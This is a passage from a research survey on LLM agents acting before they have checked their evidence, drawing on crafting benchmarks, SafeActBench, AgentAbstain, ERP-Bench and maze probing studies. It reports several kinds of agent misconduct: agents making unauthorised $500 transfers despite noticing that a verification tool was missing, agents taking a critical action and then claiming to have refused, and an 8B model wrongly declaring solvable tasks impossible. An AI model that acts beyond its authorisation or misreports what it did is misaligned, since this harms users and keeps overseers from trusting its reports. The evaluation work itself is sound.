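The loop also shows why the last observation is a poor guide to the cause of a failure. Cao and colleagues omit the middle of the run, but the visible cycle has four steps: ink sac, wither rose, black dye, inventory. If the cycle repeated unchanged, the agent would pick up another wither rose at step 20, the step limit, and the published log does end there. In a table like the one for Prefix-GRPO, this run would count as "still acquiring items". With a limit of 21 steps, the last observation would be the refusal of black dye, and the run would count as "the item is unavailable", even though the agent's mistake was the same.

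### Crafts attempted before the ingredients were in hand

In other published runs, agents do try to craft too early, and some of those runs still succeed. In one successful run, the stronger model whose behaviour Wang and colleagues used for training had to craft warped planks, which require warped stems. Its first command was to craft the planks. The environment returned a message that it couldn't find enough items, and the model then fetched a stem. The failed attempt used one turn and no materials.

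A MineCollab transcript shows the same thing with two agents, Andy and Jill, who had to make a carrot on a stick from a carrot and a fishing rod. It comes from training data that White and colleagues filtered to keep only successful runs:

1. Jill announces that she has a fishing rod and some carrots, then checks her inventory. She has one oak plank and one piece of string.
2. Andy says that he is giving her a carrot. Jill thanks him and checks again, but the carrot hasn't arrived.
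3. Andy says that he has made a fishing rod and is handing it over.
4. Jill states that she now has everything she needs and tries to craft the carrot on a stick. The environment refuses because she doesn't have the resources.
5. Jill checks her inventory, finds the carrot and the rod, and issues the same craft command again.

Jill chose the right craft at step 4, but her only evidence for it was Andy's message. She had already seen at step 2 that a promised item might not be there yet. She could have checked the inventory before crafting to find out whether to wait. This is the missing-facts form of premature action, except that the attempt did no harm because the environment blocked it.

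The environment blocks only illegal crafts, so a refused attempt shows that an agent acts before checking its stock, but not whether it would also waste materials on an item it doesn't need.

In another MineCollab run, two agents started collecting materials before adding up what they already had. A bookshelf takes 6 planks and 3 books. Andy had 4 planks and 2 books, and Jill had some planks and a book, so they had enough books between them. Andy called a planning tool, which listed the items missing from his own stock: 1 log for the remaining planks, plus sugar cane and rabbit hide for a third book. He proposed that Jill look for sugar cane and went to collect logs himself. He took six, enough for 24 planks, although the tool had listed only one.

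Every item on the tool's list was correct for an agent working alone. The agents' mistake was acting on the list without checking whether Jill's book and planks already covered the shortfall, although Jill had told Andy about them at the start of the conversation. Collecting six logs was legal and did no lasting damage, but the pair had no good reason to do it. This is a clearer case of premature action than Jill's rejected craft command, because here the environment carried out the command. It would be easy to miss in a count of crafting errors, since the unnecessary action was collecting logs.

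### An invented recipe

Plancraft includes a case in which the agent acts on a recipe that doesn't exist. Dagan and colleagues published four runs of Llama 3.1 8B on the same task, making light grey glazed terracotta, with different tools available. The agent already had a piece of light grey terracotta and could have completed the task in one action by smelting it.

In one run without recipe search, the agent decided it needed clay and four pieces of terracotta. It worked backwards through grey concrete powder, gravel and water, none of which the real recipe uses. While following this plan, it smelted an item from another slot. The environment accepted the action because the command was valid, and the agent continued until the step limit.

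By the three questions for judging a craft, the smelting was legal and unneeded. It was also premature, because nothing the agent had observed supported the recipe it was using. But this agent had no search tool, so it couldn't have looked the recipe up. At most, it could have tried the simplest option first or recognised that it was guessing.

A second run without search succeeded, although the reasoning was no better. The agent believed it needed a dye and considered extracting one from a black bed. It moved an irrelevant item, then smelted the terracotta, which completed the task. In both runs, the agent acted on recipes it had made up.

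With search available, the agent found the correct recipe and smelted the terracotta at once. Dagan and colleagues then added a command for declaring a task impossible. The agent found the recipe again but declared the task impossible, stating in the same sentence that it had no light grey terracotta and that it had one piece. Stopping too soon in this way was common. The 8B model used the command in about 85% of runs, although most of the tasks were solvable, and its success rate on solvable tasks fell from 22% to 12%. The 70B model's rate fell only from 67% to 65%.

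Declaring a task impossible ends the run, so an agent should check the evidence as carefully as it would before crafting an item. The 8B model had the recipe and the ingredient in view but did not compare them properly. A test that scores only crafts would miss this error because the agent didn't craft anything.

### A pickaxe that was one step short

The published run that comes closest to showing an agent fail to calculate what it needs is from the full game of Minecraft, where agents also have to find and mine their materials. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how its own agent and an earlier one, Optimus-1, tried to make a wooden pickaxe. Both had to collect logs, turn them into planks, make sticks, make a crafting table and then make the pickaxe.

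Optimus-1 completed the first four stages, but its plan had not allowed for the planks used to make the crafting table. Its first attempt to craft the pickaxe failed because it had too few planks left. The agent then made a new plan, mined another log, turned it into four planks and crafted the pickaxe.

Making a wooden pickaxe from scratch in Minecraft takes 9 planks: 4 for the crafting table, 2 for a batch of sticks and 3 for the pickaxe itself. A log gives 4 planks, so the agent needs three logs. An agent that leaves out the table counts only 5 planks, so two logs seem more than enough. After making the table and the sticks from those 8 planks, it has 2 left but needs 3 for the pickaxe.

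Each craft in this sequence was necessary, including the table, so each would pass the test for a single craft. The error was starting the plan before the total was complete. Optimus-1 needed only a short detour to recover because more trees were available. With a fixed stock of two logs, it could never have reached the goal and would have discovered this only at the final step. Wu and colleagues' agent received the full recipe chain from a database in advance and finished without replanning.

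### When the craft is right but the execution fails

Some crafting failures have nothing to do with when or why the agent decided to act. Wu and colleagues tested their agent on 53 Minecraft tasks, with GPT-4o as the planner and separate programs to move the character and operate the crafting screen. The agent succeeded in 76% of the tasks. They attribute all the failures to five causes but don't report how many failures each cause produced.

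On tasks that require iron or more advanced materials, the agent failed mainly because the cursor missed its target. The program that places ingredients in the grid calculates cursor movements without using the screen image. Small errors build up until a click lands outside the intended cell and the ingredient doesn't go in. The agent can then attempt the same craft more than 100 times. In these runs, it had completed every earlier stage and chosen the right item at the right time, so a better plan wouldn't have changed the outcome. Giving the program visual feedback from the grid might have prevented the failure.

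In other runs, the agent made a crafting table, placed it and moved away, and then could no longer reach it. The program that moves the character has a memory of only about six seconds, and it sometimes searched for thousands of steps without finding anything useful.

The remaining two causes concern the plan. Some plans used worst-case quantities, so an agent that started with 10 cobblestone went to mine more because its plan listed 11. This is nearly the reverse of premature crafting, since the agent may already have enough. Other plans stopped short of the target. In one case, the goal was an iron item but the plan ended with a wooden axe, because the system had retrieved an example from an easier task. When Wu and colleagues had the planner consult the recipe database every time, the system completed 11 of 17 iron tasks, up from 0. A goal check would also catch this error before the agent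 gathered anything, because the plan's last item doesn't match the goal.

Errors in reading the screen can also make an agent look as if it acted prematurely, even if it checked its inventory first. Dagan and colleagues tested Plancraft with pictures of the inventory instead of text. They trained a separate vision program to list the items, and it got both the type and the quantity right for 86% of them. With these lists, the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 18% to 13%.

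Agents sometimes fail for the more trivial reason that they get an item's name wrong. The TextCraft prompt that Wang and colleagues used tells the agent to check the exact item names after a failed command, and a MineCollab recipe includes a warning to search for "potatoes", not "potato". An agent that misspells an ingredient may have a sound plan and sound timing, and need only correct the word. But a misspelled item and an item that can't be fetched directly may both produce a message that the item could not be found, so a count based on such messages could combine the two.

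### How much premature crafting the counts could contain

Neither Wang and colleagues' categories nor Wu and colleagues' five causes include premature crafting. The nearest categories give only wide bounds on how common it could be.

When the environment accepts a premature craft, it returns a message that the agent has crafted something. If a failed TextCraft run ends on such a craft, it is one of the 30 that ended with an item other than the target. Some of those 30 crafts, perhaps all, made intermediate items that the task required, and the agent ran out of turns before it could use them. So between 0 and about 30 of the 147 failed runs, or at most about a fifth, ended on an accepted premature craft.

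The 42 runs that ended with too few ingredients are harder to interpret because three different mistakes produce the same final message. The agent may have tried to craft before collecting anything, as in the warped-planks run. It may have miscounted, like Optimus-1, or used up the ingredients earlier on something it didn't need. An accepted craft caused the shortage only in the last case.

These figures also cover only the final turn of each failed run. A premature craft could have occurred in any of the 29 turns before it, or in any of the 653 successful runs. The warped-planks and carrot-on-a-stick examples come from collections of successful runs, so a study of failures alone would have missed them. TextCraft agents can always fetch more materials, so many of their premature crafts probably occur in runs that succeed.

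Published evidence shows that agents act too early in crafting tests, but not how often. An evaluator could measure the rate from the logs by counting the crafts that produce more than the goal still requires, in both successful and failed TextCraft runs. The same count in Plancraft would also show how often an unneeded craft makes the goal unreachable.

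## Testing for premature action when tools change records

Tasks involving refunds or patient records have no recipes from which an evaluator can calculate the required write actions. To test for premature action, the evaluator has to reconstruct what information the agent had when it took each write action.

### Scoring the action as well as the outcome

In the earlier example, the agent looks up charge C1 and then refunds C2. If C2 happens to qualify for a refund, some tests would pass this run and others would fail it.

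Many tests compare only the final records with those a correct run would leave. This refund passes because the customer received the right amount for the right charge. Such tests can also pass agents that do nothing. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites an earlier finding that agents that take no action pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because its scoring program accepts empty responses.

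A stricter test also checks the order of the tool calls. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents RUT-Bench, in which a run succeeds only if the agent makes every essential call, follows rules such as checking a room's availability before booking it, and leaves the correct final state. None of the 19 models tested succeeded in as many as 40% of runs. But a rule about tool order alone would not catch the mistake in the refund example, because the agent did look up a charge before refunding one.

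*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Lin and colleagues describe it as testing whether an agent's read actions gave it the information that the policy requires before a write action. It shows that agents can skip policy checks and still reach the correct final state, so an end-state test would count these runs as successes. However, Lin and colleagues judge that it only partly tests whether the information concerns the right object.

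SafeActBench requires evidence for every write action. While the agent works, a program keeps an Evidence Ledger, which records each fact together with the tool call that returned it and the object it describes. When the agent attempts a write, the program checks the ledger for valid evidence of each fact on the case's hidden list of requirements. If the agent tries to refund C2, for example, an entry about C1 doesn't count. The same rule applies to the results of earlier actions. If a message to the customer needs the identifier that a refund returns, the agent must wait for the refund to go through and then use that identifier. The scoring doesn't use a language model.

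To check the lists of requirements, Lin and colleagues had two annotators from their research team reconstruct them for 120 cases without seeing the originals. The annotators agreed in 96% of cases on whether the evidence supported the action, and in 87% of 813 judgements on whether the agent had established a particular requirement. In a separate audit of 300 agent runs, reviewers disagreed with the program's verdict on five. Scoring errors of this size could not explain the benchmark's rates of early action.

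### How often agents acted early

SafeActBench has 656 cases from customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. In 86 cases, the model only judges a proposed action. Another 175 require an investigation that ends without any write action, 131 require exactly one write action, and 264 require several that depend on one another. Lin and colleagues ran each of five models in two harnesses, one associated with the model's family and a ReAct harness shared by all five, with three runs per case.

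The single-action cases are the clearest test of premature action. Each has a correct write action, so the agent can fail only by acting at the wrong time, getting the details of the action wrong, or not acting at all. A correct run takes about six lookups. Of the episodes in which the agent tried to act, the early-action rate below is the share in which it first tried before completing the required lookups. The success rate covers only episodes in which the agent completed the lookups and then tried to act.

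| Model | Acted early, own harness | Acted early, shared harness | Success after complete evidence, own harness | Success after complete evidence, shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 43.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 50.4% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 39.1% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 37.0% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 46.3% | 97.7% | 93.2% |

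Agents acted early in 37.0% to 66.9% of the episodes in which they tried to act. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time. In one failure after seeing the evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol read the correct identifier for a bibliography and then submitted a different one.

These success rates don't prove that agents would do as well on the remaining cases if they had to finish their lookups, because the cases in which they did finish may have been easier.

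The early-action rate also counts an agent that completes five of six lookups before acting the same as one that completes none. It includes correct actions too, which may be common, since agents that often act early when an action is allowed seldom act when it isn't. In the 175 cases that required no write action, Claude Opus 5 in its own harness succeeded in 63.4% of episodes and stopped too soon, without acting, in another 34.9%, so it tried to act in at most 1.7%. The same subtraction gives a maximum of 18.3% for the worst configuration.

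Another experiment by Lin and colleagues also suggests that an agent can often reach the right decision without having established everything that would justify it. They made three versions of 33 of the single-action tasks, giving 99 scenarios: one version in which a proposed action was right, one in which it contained an error and one in which a decisive record was missing. The agent could look up evidence but only had to choose between allowing, blocking and deferring the action, and its score didn't depend on how thoroughly it had investigated. In their own harnesses, Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 94.9% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol in 93.9%. The task was easier because the action was proposed to them, so these figures don't measure how often the models' premature actions were right.

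Tasks with several actions give an agent more opportunities to act early. When the actions formed a simple chain, agents attempted at least one action before meeting all its requirements in between 12.1% and 80.3% of episodes. In one case with branching steps, Claude Opus 5 had to submit a compliance report, archive the receipt, create a deadline task and close the filing. It made 21 lookups and completed the first three actions correctly, but the environment rejected the fourth because the agent had not established the required legal rule from the specified source.

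### How the harness changes the failure

Switching harnesses changed the early-action rate by less than five percentage points for four of the five models. GLM-5.2's rate fell from 66.9% in its own harness to 46.3% in the shared one, but its success rate on the same cases hardly changed, going from 32.1% to 31.3%.

This is because GLM-5.2 made no attempt to act in 37% of episodes in the shared harness, compared with 1% in its own. Across all episodes, early action fell from 66% to 29%, but failure to act rose by almost as much. Comparing the two harnesses on early action alone would show a large improvement, even though the user was no better off.

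Across all the interactive cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did 4.4 points better in its own harness and GLM-5.2 did 6.8 points worse. The differences for the other three models were small enough to be due to chance. A model can have similar totals in both harnesses but different results on many individual cases. For example, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in only one of the two harnesses on 134 of 570 cases, judged by the majority of three runs.

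### When the decisive record is missing

An agent may skip a lookup because the lookup would have made no difference, so Lin and colleagues tested whether agents wait for decisive evidence by making one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash in their own harnesses. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than when the record was available, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of episodes.

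In 65 of the 66 episodes in which an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have returned the missing record. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called that tool an average of 2.57 times per episode, up from 1.12 when the record was available. The logs don't establish that the agents saw that the exact record was missing before they acted. But a remedy that only makes agents search more may not help much here, because these agents already searched more when the record was missing.

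Lin and colleagues then varied what the agent was told while keeping the record unavailable:

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted | GLM-5.2 acted | Qwen3.8-Flash acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Task described as urgent | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |
| Warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| Relevant tool results presented together | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
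| Requester says the missing record is satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

Neither urgency nor the warning had a clear effect. With only 43 cases, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the warning didn't solve the problem. Presenting the relevant results together had a clear effect only on Qwen3.8-Flash.

The requester's claim that somebody had checked the record had the largest effect. It made all three agents much less likely to act, although one might expect such an assurance to encourage them. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the available records than to missing evidence alone. The claim may also have helped by drawing the agents' attention to the missing evidence.

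This experiment did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be more careful. In the 99-scenario test, 33 scenarios lacked a decisive record. Running in their own harnesses, Claude Opus 5 made five errors across all 99 scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol made six, so neither can have approved the action in close to half of those 33. But that test listed deferring as one of three choices, whereas an agent working on an ordinary task has to think of it unprompted.

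### Acting before noticing a reason to stop

An agent that has to rebook a customer should find a replacement flight before cancelling the original. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed agents that cancelled the flight, discovered that there was no suitable alternative and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Seven of the 17 models they tested cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

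Their benchmark, AgentAbstain, consists of 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound. The other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or two records that conflict. The agent must complete the first task and either refuse the second or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. (FixedBench applies a narrower test of restraint, by giving coding agents bugs that somebody has already fixed.)

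The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. A failed pair does not necessarily involve premature action. Half of the pairs ask only for a report or an analysis, so an agent can fail them without changing any records. An agent can also fail a pair by failing the sound task.

Liu and colleagues separately counted runs in which the agent took the critical action and then claimed to have refused. They call this post-hoc abstention and found it in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back. Of these 115 runs, 98 were on tasks that change records, or about 4% of the runs on such tasks. The rate was higher for some models, such as GPT-5.1 at 10.1%. This count leaves out runs in which the agent takes the wrong action and never notices, because the agent doesn't then claim to have refused.

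For some triggers, the agent could learn of the problem only by using its tools. In 74% of failures on these triggers, it had already seen the problem in a tool result and went ahead anyway. When such a run ends in a write, the agent had the information it needed but acted before it finished reasoning. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised $500 transfers.

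The models were not noticeably more cautious on tasks that would change records. A language-model judge classified 63% of responses as refusals on those tasks and 62% on tasks that asked only for information.

### Guessed schemas and partial matches

Reading logs by hand can reveal kinds of premature action that a scoring program was not designed to count. Roig (2025) read 900 logs for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* They covered three models and ten tasks involving files, spreadsheets and databases, with 30 logs for each model on each task. Roig lists "premature action without grounding" as one of four recurring failures. A typical example is an agent that guesses the names of a database's tables and columns instead of looking them up.

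This category is broader than premature action as defined here. A database query with a guessed column name is usually a read action, so if it fails, the agent loses only a turn. The guess does more harm if the query runs on the wrong column and the agent writes the result to a file as its answer.

One task also shows how a guess can go unnoticed. The agent has to create two files in a directory that doesn't exist, but the instructions don't say that the directory is missing. The agent can check for the directory, guess correctly that it must create one, or try to write the files and recover from the error. All three approaches can pass because the benchmark grades only the outcome. The study tested Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all without extended reasoning, so it is better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is in newer agents.

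In customer service, an agent may commit to a partial match, an option that meets the requirements it has considered so far but not all of them. For example, a customer might ask for a vegetarian meal and then add that it must arrive by seven, and the agent might order from the first vegetarian restaurant it finds without checking the delivery time.

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind by changing how simulated customers behave. Their method searches for customer personalities that make an agent fail while the task remains solvable. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the average score on food-delivery tasks fell from 66.7% to 41.7%. People checked 150 failed runs and found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143, so impossible tasks rarely explained the failures.

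Xie and colleagues then examined 139 pairs of runs. In each pair, the agent succeeded with the ordinary simulated customer and failed on the same task with a difficult one. One of the three weaknesses they identified was that the agent committed before it had resolved all the relevant options or constraints. Customers who revealed their requests a piece at a time often appeared in runs where the agent failed to list all the options. They treat these links as associations, since one customer behaviour could accompany several failures. They also selected only pairs in which one run had failed, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how often agents commit too early in ordinary service.

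### Scheduling production before the parts arrive

Rana and Ivanov's ERP-Bench is the closest workplace counterpart to crafting. It has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, software that companies use to record their orders, stock and production. A bill of materials replaces the recipe, and subassemblies are the intermediate items. Components also take time to arrive, so the agent has to work out when it can make something as well as how many it needs.

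In one run, GLM-5.1 correctly calculated that it needed 64 new units of a product. It then went wrong as follows:

1. It scheduled production of the 64 units and their 64 subassemblies for the start of the run, and ordered the components from suppliers.
2. It recorded the components as received, although the suppliers' delivery times had not passed.
3. When the production orders became invalid, it cancelled them and created new ones.
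4. It kept the old purchase orders, which still referred to the cancelled production orders, and tried to correct the references afterwards.

The production order would pass the test of whether a crafted item is needed, because the product was needed and the quantity was right. A crafting game would have prevented the agent from making the item without its ingredients, but Odoo let it schedule production before the components could arrive. The agent should have used the stock and the suppliers' delivery times to work out when it would first have every component, scheduled the subassemblies no earlier than that date, and scheduled the finished product after them.

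Another run resembles the unneeded second batch of sticks. GPT-5.5, operating Odoo through screenshots, worked out that it should accept only one customer order and that existing stock appeared to cover it. It then remarked that a purchase order was "not strictly necessary" and created one anyway. The purchase was a mistake, but it's hard to call it premature, because the agent had already worked out why it was unnecessary. Someone who saw only the final records could not have told this purchase from one made by an agent that had never checked the stock.

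Rana and Ivanov describe scheduling production before its inputs can arrive as a common mistake among agents that operate Odoo through code, but they don't count it separately. Of 3,482 failed runs by these agents, 68.9% broke at least one timing rule, a category that also includes late purchases and late deliveries. A run can fall into several categories at once. Rana and Ivanov score only the final records, so an agent that guesses a production date without looking up the delivery times will pass if the guess works.

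### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The published figures use different events and different sets of runs:

| Source | What the figure counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | First attempt to act came before the required lookups were complete | Single-action episodes with an attempt to act | 37.0–66.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Any attempt to act | Episodes with a decisive record missing | 46.5–53.5% |
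| Liu and colleagues (AgentAbstain) | Critical action followed by a claim to have refused | Runs in which the agent should have held back | 2.6% |
| Rana and Ivanov | Final records that break a timing rule | Failed runs by agents using code | 68.9% |

The table's figures for SafeActBench and AgentAbstain count different errors, so they do not show that premature action is at least fourteen times as common in SafeActBench. SafeActBench's 37.0–66.9% comes from cases in which an action was right but the agent took it too soon, while AgentAbstain's 2.6% comes from cases in which the agent should not have acted at all. No run could count towards both figures, even if the same agent produced them.

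The results also depend on how strict the requirements are. If a case required a seventh lookup, an agent that makes the original six and then acts would be classed as premature instead of justified, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. All of these tests use tasks chosen or built to include something to check, so none of them estimates how often agents act too early in everyday use.

A fair comparison of two agents needs the same cases, requirements and harness for both. It should also include how often each agent failed to act when it should have, because GLM-5.2 reduced its early actions largely by not acting.

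## Why agents act before they have checked

A log can show that an agent acted too early, but it rarely shows why. An agent that crafts sticks it doesn't need may have considered only the immediate result of crafting them, continued a familiar sequence without checking the goal, or had the right count and ignored it. These causes need different remedies. A developer can often tell them apart by changing one thing in a saved run and letting the agent continue from there.

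### Choosing by the next step alone

An agent may choose each action by how good it looks now, without working out what it will make possible or impossible later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a rule of this kind. In their model, the agent gives each available action a a score û(s, a) in the current state s, and takes the action with the highest score:

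π(s) = argmaxₐ û(s, a)

Computer scientists call this a greedy policy. The score may carry no information about what happens after the action.

Their first proposition is that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose that in some state the score ranks action a above action b, by however small a margin. Then for any amount M, there is an environment in which the greedy agent earns nothing although another choice would have earned M. The proof constructs one with two branches:

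1. At the start, the agent can take a or b. Neither pays anything immediately.
2. After a, the only available action ends the task and pays 0.
3. After b, the only available action ends the task and pays M.

The greedy agent takes a because a has the higher score, and it finishes with 0, whereas an agent that took b would finish with M. Since M can be any number, there is no limit to how much the greedy agent can lose. The proof can be extended to a longer task by adding steps that give no reward.

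The same thing happens in the earlier choice between oak and birch planks. Both woods make the same sticks, so an agent whose score slightly favours oak will use up the oak planks it needs for the pressure plate.

The second proposition shows that beam search doesn't help in the worst case. Beam search keeps several partial sequences of actions instead of one, but it uses the same scores to decide which to drop. Suppose the agent keeps B sequences and can choose from B + 1 decoy actions, each of which scores 1 and leads to nothing, and one good action that scores 0 and leads to M. After the first step, decoys fill all B places, so the agent has dropped the good action before seeing where it leads. A wider beam would keep the good action in this example, but for any beam width, an environment can contain enough decoys to fill it.

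Both proofs start with a fixed score and then construct an environment in which it fails. They show that a greedy agent isn't guaranteed to do well, but they don't show how often it will do badly. A greedy agent would choose well if its score happened to reflect later consequences. How closely language-model agents fit the greedy model is also debatable. An agent that writes "if I use the oak now, I can't make the plate" has looked ahead, even though it produces one action at a time.

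Wang and colleagues therefore tested agents on questions about a knowledge graph, a network of entities, such as people and places, linked by labelled relations. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent moves from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained a route to the answer, so missing data could not explain a failure. The default model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

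The researchers then identified "myopic traps" at the first step, which are actions that rank near the top by their immediate score but make the answer unreachable, or much further away than another action would. Across three sets of questions, the greedy agent began with a trap 55.6% of the time, and beam search, which kept eight sequences, did so 71.9% of the time. Simulating two steps ahead reduced the rate to 23.6%. The greedy agent made its first mistake at step 1.6 on average and recovered from it in only 5.4% of cases.

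A further experiment controlled the first action. The differences between the strategies disappeared when every agent had to begin with a correct action, and all the agents failed when they had to begin with a trap. The second result is partly true by definition, since some traps make the answer unreachable. The first is more informative because it suggests that the greedy agent could manage the rest of the task after a correct first action.

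The trap rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because an action must score well to count as a trap, which selects for the mistakes a greedy agent is likely to make. Moving around a graph is also a read action, so the results are evidence about early commitment and only indirect evidence about premature action. Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores where some plausible actions lead to dead ends. A ReAct agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 61.3% of its tasks, and 66.7% with beam search. Current models write much longer reasoning than the models in these tests, and that reasoning may include the lookahead that a greedy policy lacks.

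A developer can test for this cause by saving the environment just before a suspect write action and running the agent from there many times, with half the runs unchanged and half including a note listing what each option would leave in stock. If the note changes the agent's choice, the agent was probably not working out the consequences for itself. The developer can also force the correct action. If the agent still fails, the early choice was not its only problem.

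### Continuing without a usable task

An agent may also choose an action because it follows naturally from the previous one, whatever the user asked for. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this by replacing the task description with "xxxx". They took 400 states from the middle of runs in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, and left the history, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. The instructions allowed the model to ask the user a question instead of acting. Each model gave ten responses per state, and the table shows the percentage that contained an action:

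| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

The models acted more often when the recent history suggested a particular next step. If an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, for example, the obvious next step is to open the safe. In ALFWorld states like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. The corresponding figures in ScienceWorld were 60.2% and 1.8%. In WebShop the difference was small, because the model acted in 89.2% of responses even when a product option was still open.

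These percentages include actions that only gather information and actions that would suit many different goals, so they don't measure how often agents act prematurely. It can also be reasonable to infer a goal from a history that looks purposeful.

Some responses are harder to defend because the model noticed that the goal was missing and acted anyway. In one WebShop state, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. It noted that the user's goal was not stated, but bought the curtains, reasoning that it would not have clicked grey unless grey was required. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 WebShop responses and acknowledged in 920 of them that the requirements were missing. GPT-5.4, which Liu and colleagues used as a judge, classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details.

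Real users rarely send a blank task but often send an incomplete one. In a second experiment, agents started new tasks with shortened or contradictory descriptions and could ask for the missing requirement. They asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 episodes. This did GPT-5.6 Sol little harm in ALFWorld, where its success rate was 90.0%, compared with 94.7% with the full description. A description such as "kettle shelf" still conveys most of the task. In ScienceWorld, the damaged descriptions left out details such as which box an item belonged in, and the model's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It failed 62 tasks with the damaged description that it completed with the full one, and in 59 of those failures it had asked nothing.

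An agent that restates its task may still fail to act on it. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which every response began by repeating the task. In one test, the trained model wrote that two phones had to go in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Checking the log for a restated goal would not have caught this mistake.

Swapping the goal is a better test than blanking it, because there is still a correct action to compare the agent's choice against. The developer keeps the saved history, changes the goal so that the next recorded action becomes wrong, and counts how often the agent takes that action anyway. The earlier crafting test works the same way, with the same planks and sticks but two different goals.

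### Acting against a known fact

Sometimes a model's action conflicts with a fact available to it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures such conflicts in a simple 9 × 9 grid maze, where gpt-oss-20b has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model sees the whole grid at every step, so it has nothing to look up.

The measure combines two estimates. Small classifiers, known as probes, read the model's internal activations and estimate its belief q(s), the probability it assigns to being in state s. A second procedure uses the agent's past choices to infer how much value g(s) it places on each state. Let T(s, a) be the state that action a leads to. The belief-action gap for an action a is then

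R = maxₐ′ E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))]

where E_q is an average over the possible states, weighted by belief. The first term is the value of the best action given the agent's beliefs, and the second is the value of the action it took. The gap is zero if the two actions are equally good.

Suppose the probes give a 75% chance that the agent is in a cell where going left is worth 4 and going right is worth 0, and a 25% chance that it is in a cell where these values are reversed. On average, left is worth 3 and right is worth 1, so if the agent goes right, the gap is 2. The study also calculates the value of perfect information. An agent that knew its cell could always get 4, so this value is 4 − 3 = 1. The two quantities correspond roughly to the two forms of premature action. A large gap suggests that the agent failed to use the information it had, and a high value of information suggests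 that it should have gathered more.

One experiment compared the action the model chose when forced to answer immediately with the action it chose after reasoning. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268 with reasoning. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the beliefs the probes recovered became less certain. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

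The estimates behind these numbers are rough. The inferred values predicted the model's action only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. The study also fitted a separate set of values for each condition, so some of the fall may come from a change in the measuring scale.

The model's answers to direct questions give evidence that doesn't depend on the inferred values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. The model also answered six questions about the state at points along its reasoning. Its preferred action changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of those changes, all six answers stayed correct, so correcting the model's understanding of the maze would not have prevented them.

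A developer can run a similar test without access to the model's activations. Just before a write action, the developer copies the run and asks the copy for the fact the action depends on, such as how many more sticks the goal requires, while the original continues. If the copy usually gives the right number and the original usually makes unneeded sticks, the agent could have worked out the answer but didn't act on it. The question may prompt a calculation that the original run never made, so it helps to ask separately about facts already written in the context.

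### Settling on an answer early

The maze study also measured when the model settled on a direction. The researchers cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose. Its choice changed six times on average, then stayed the same from a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.

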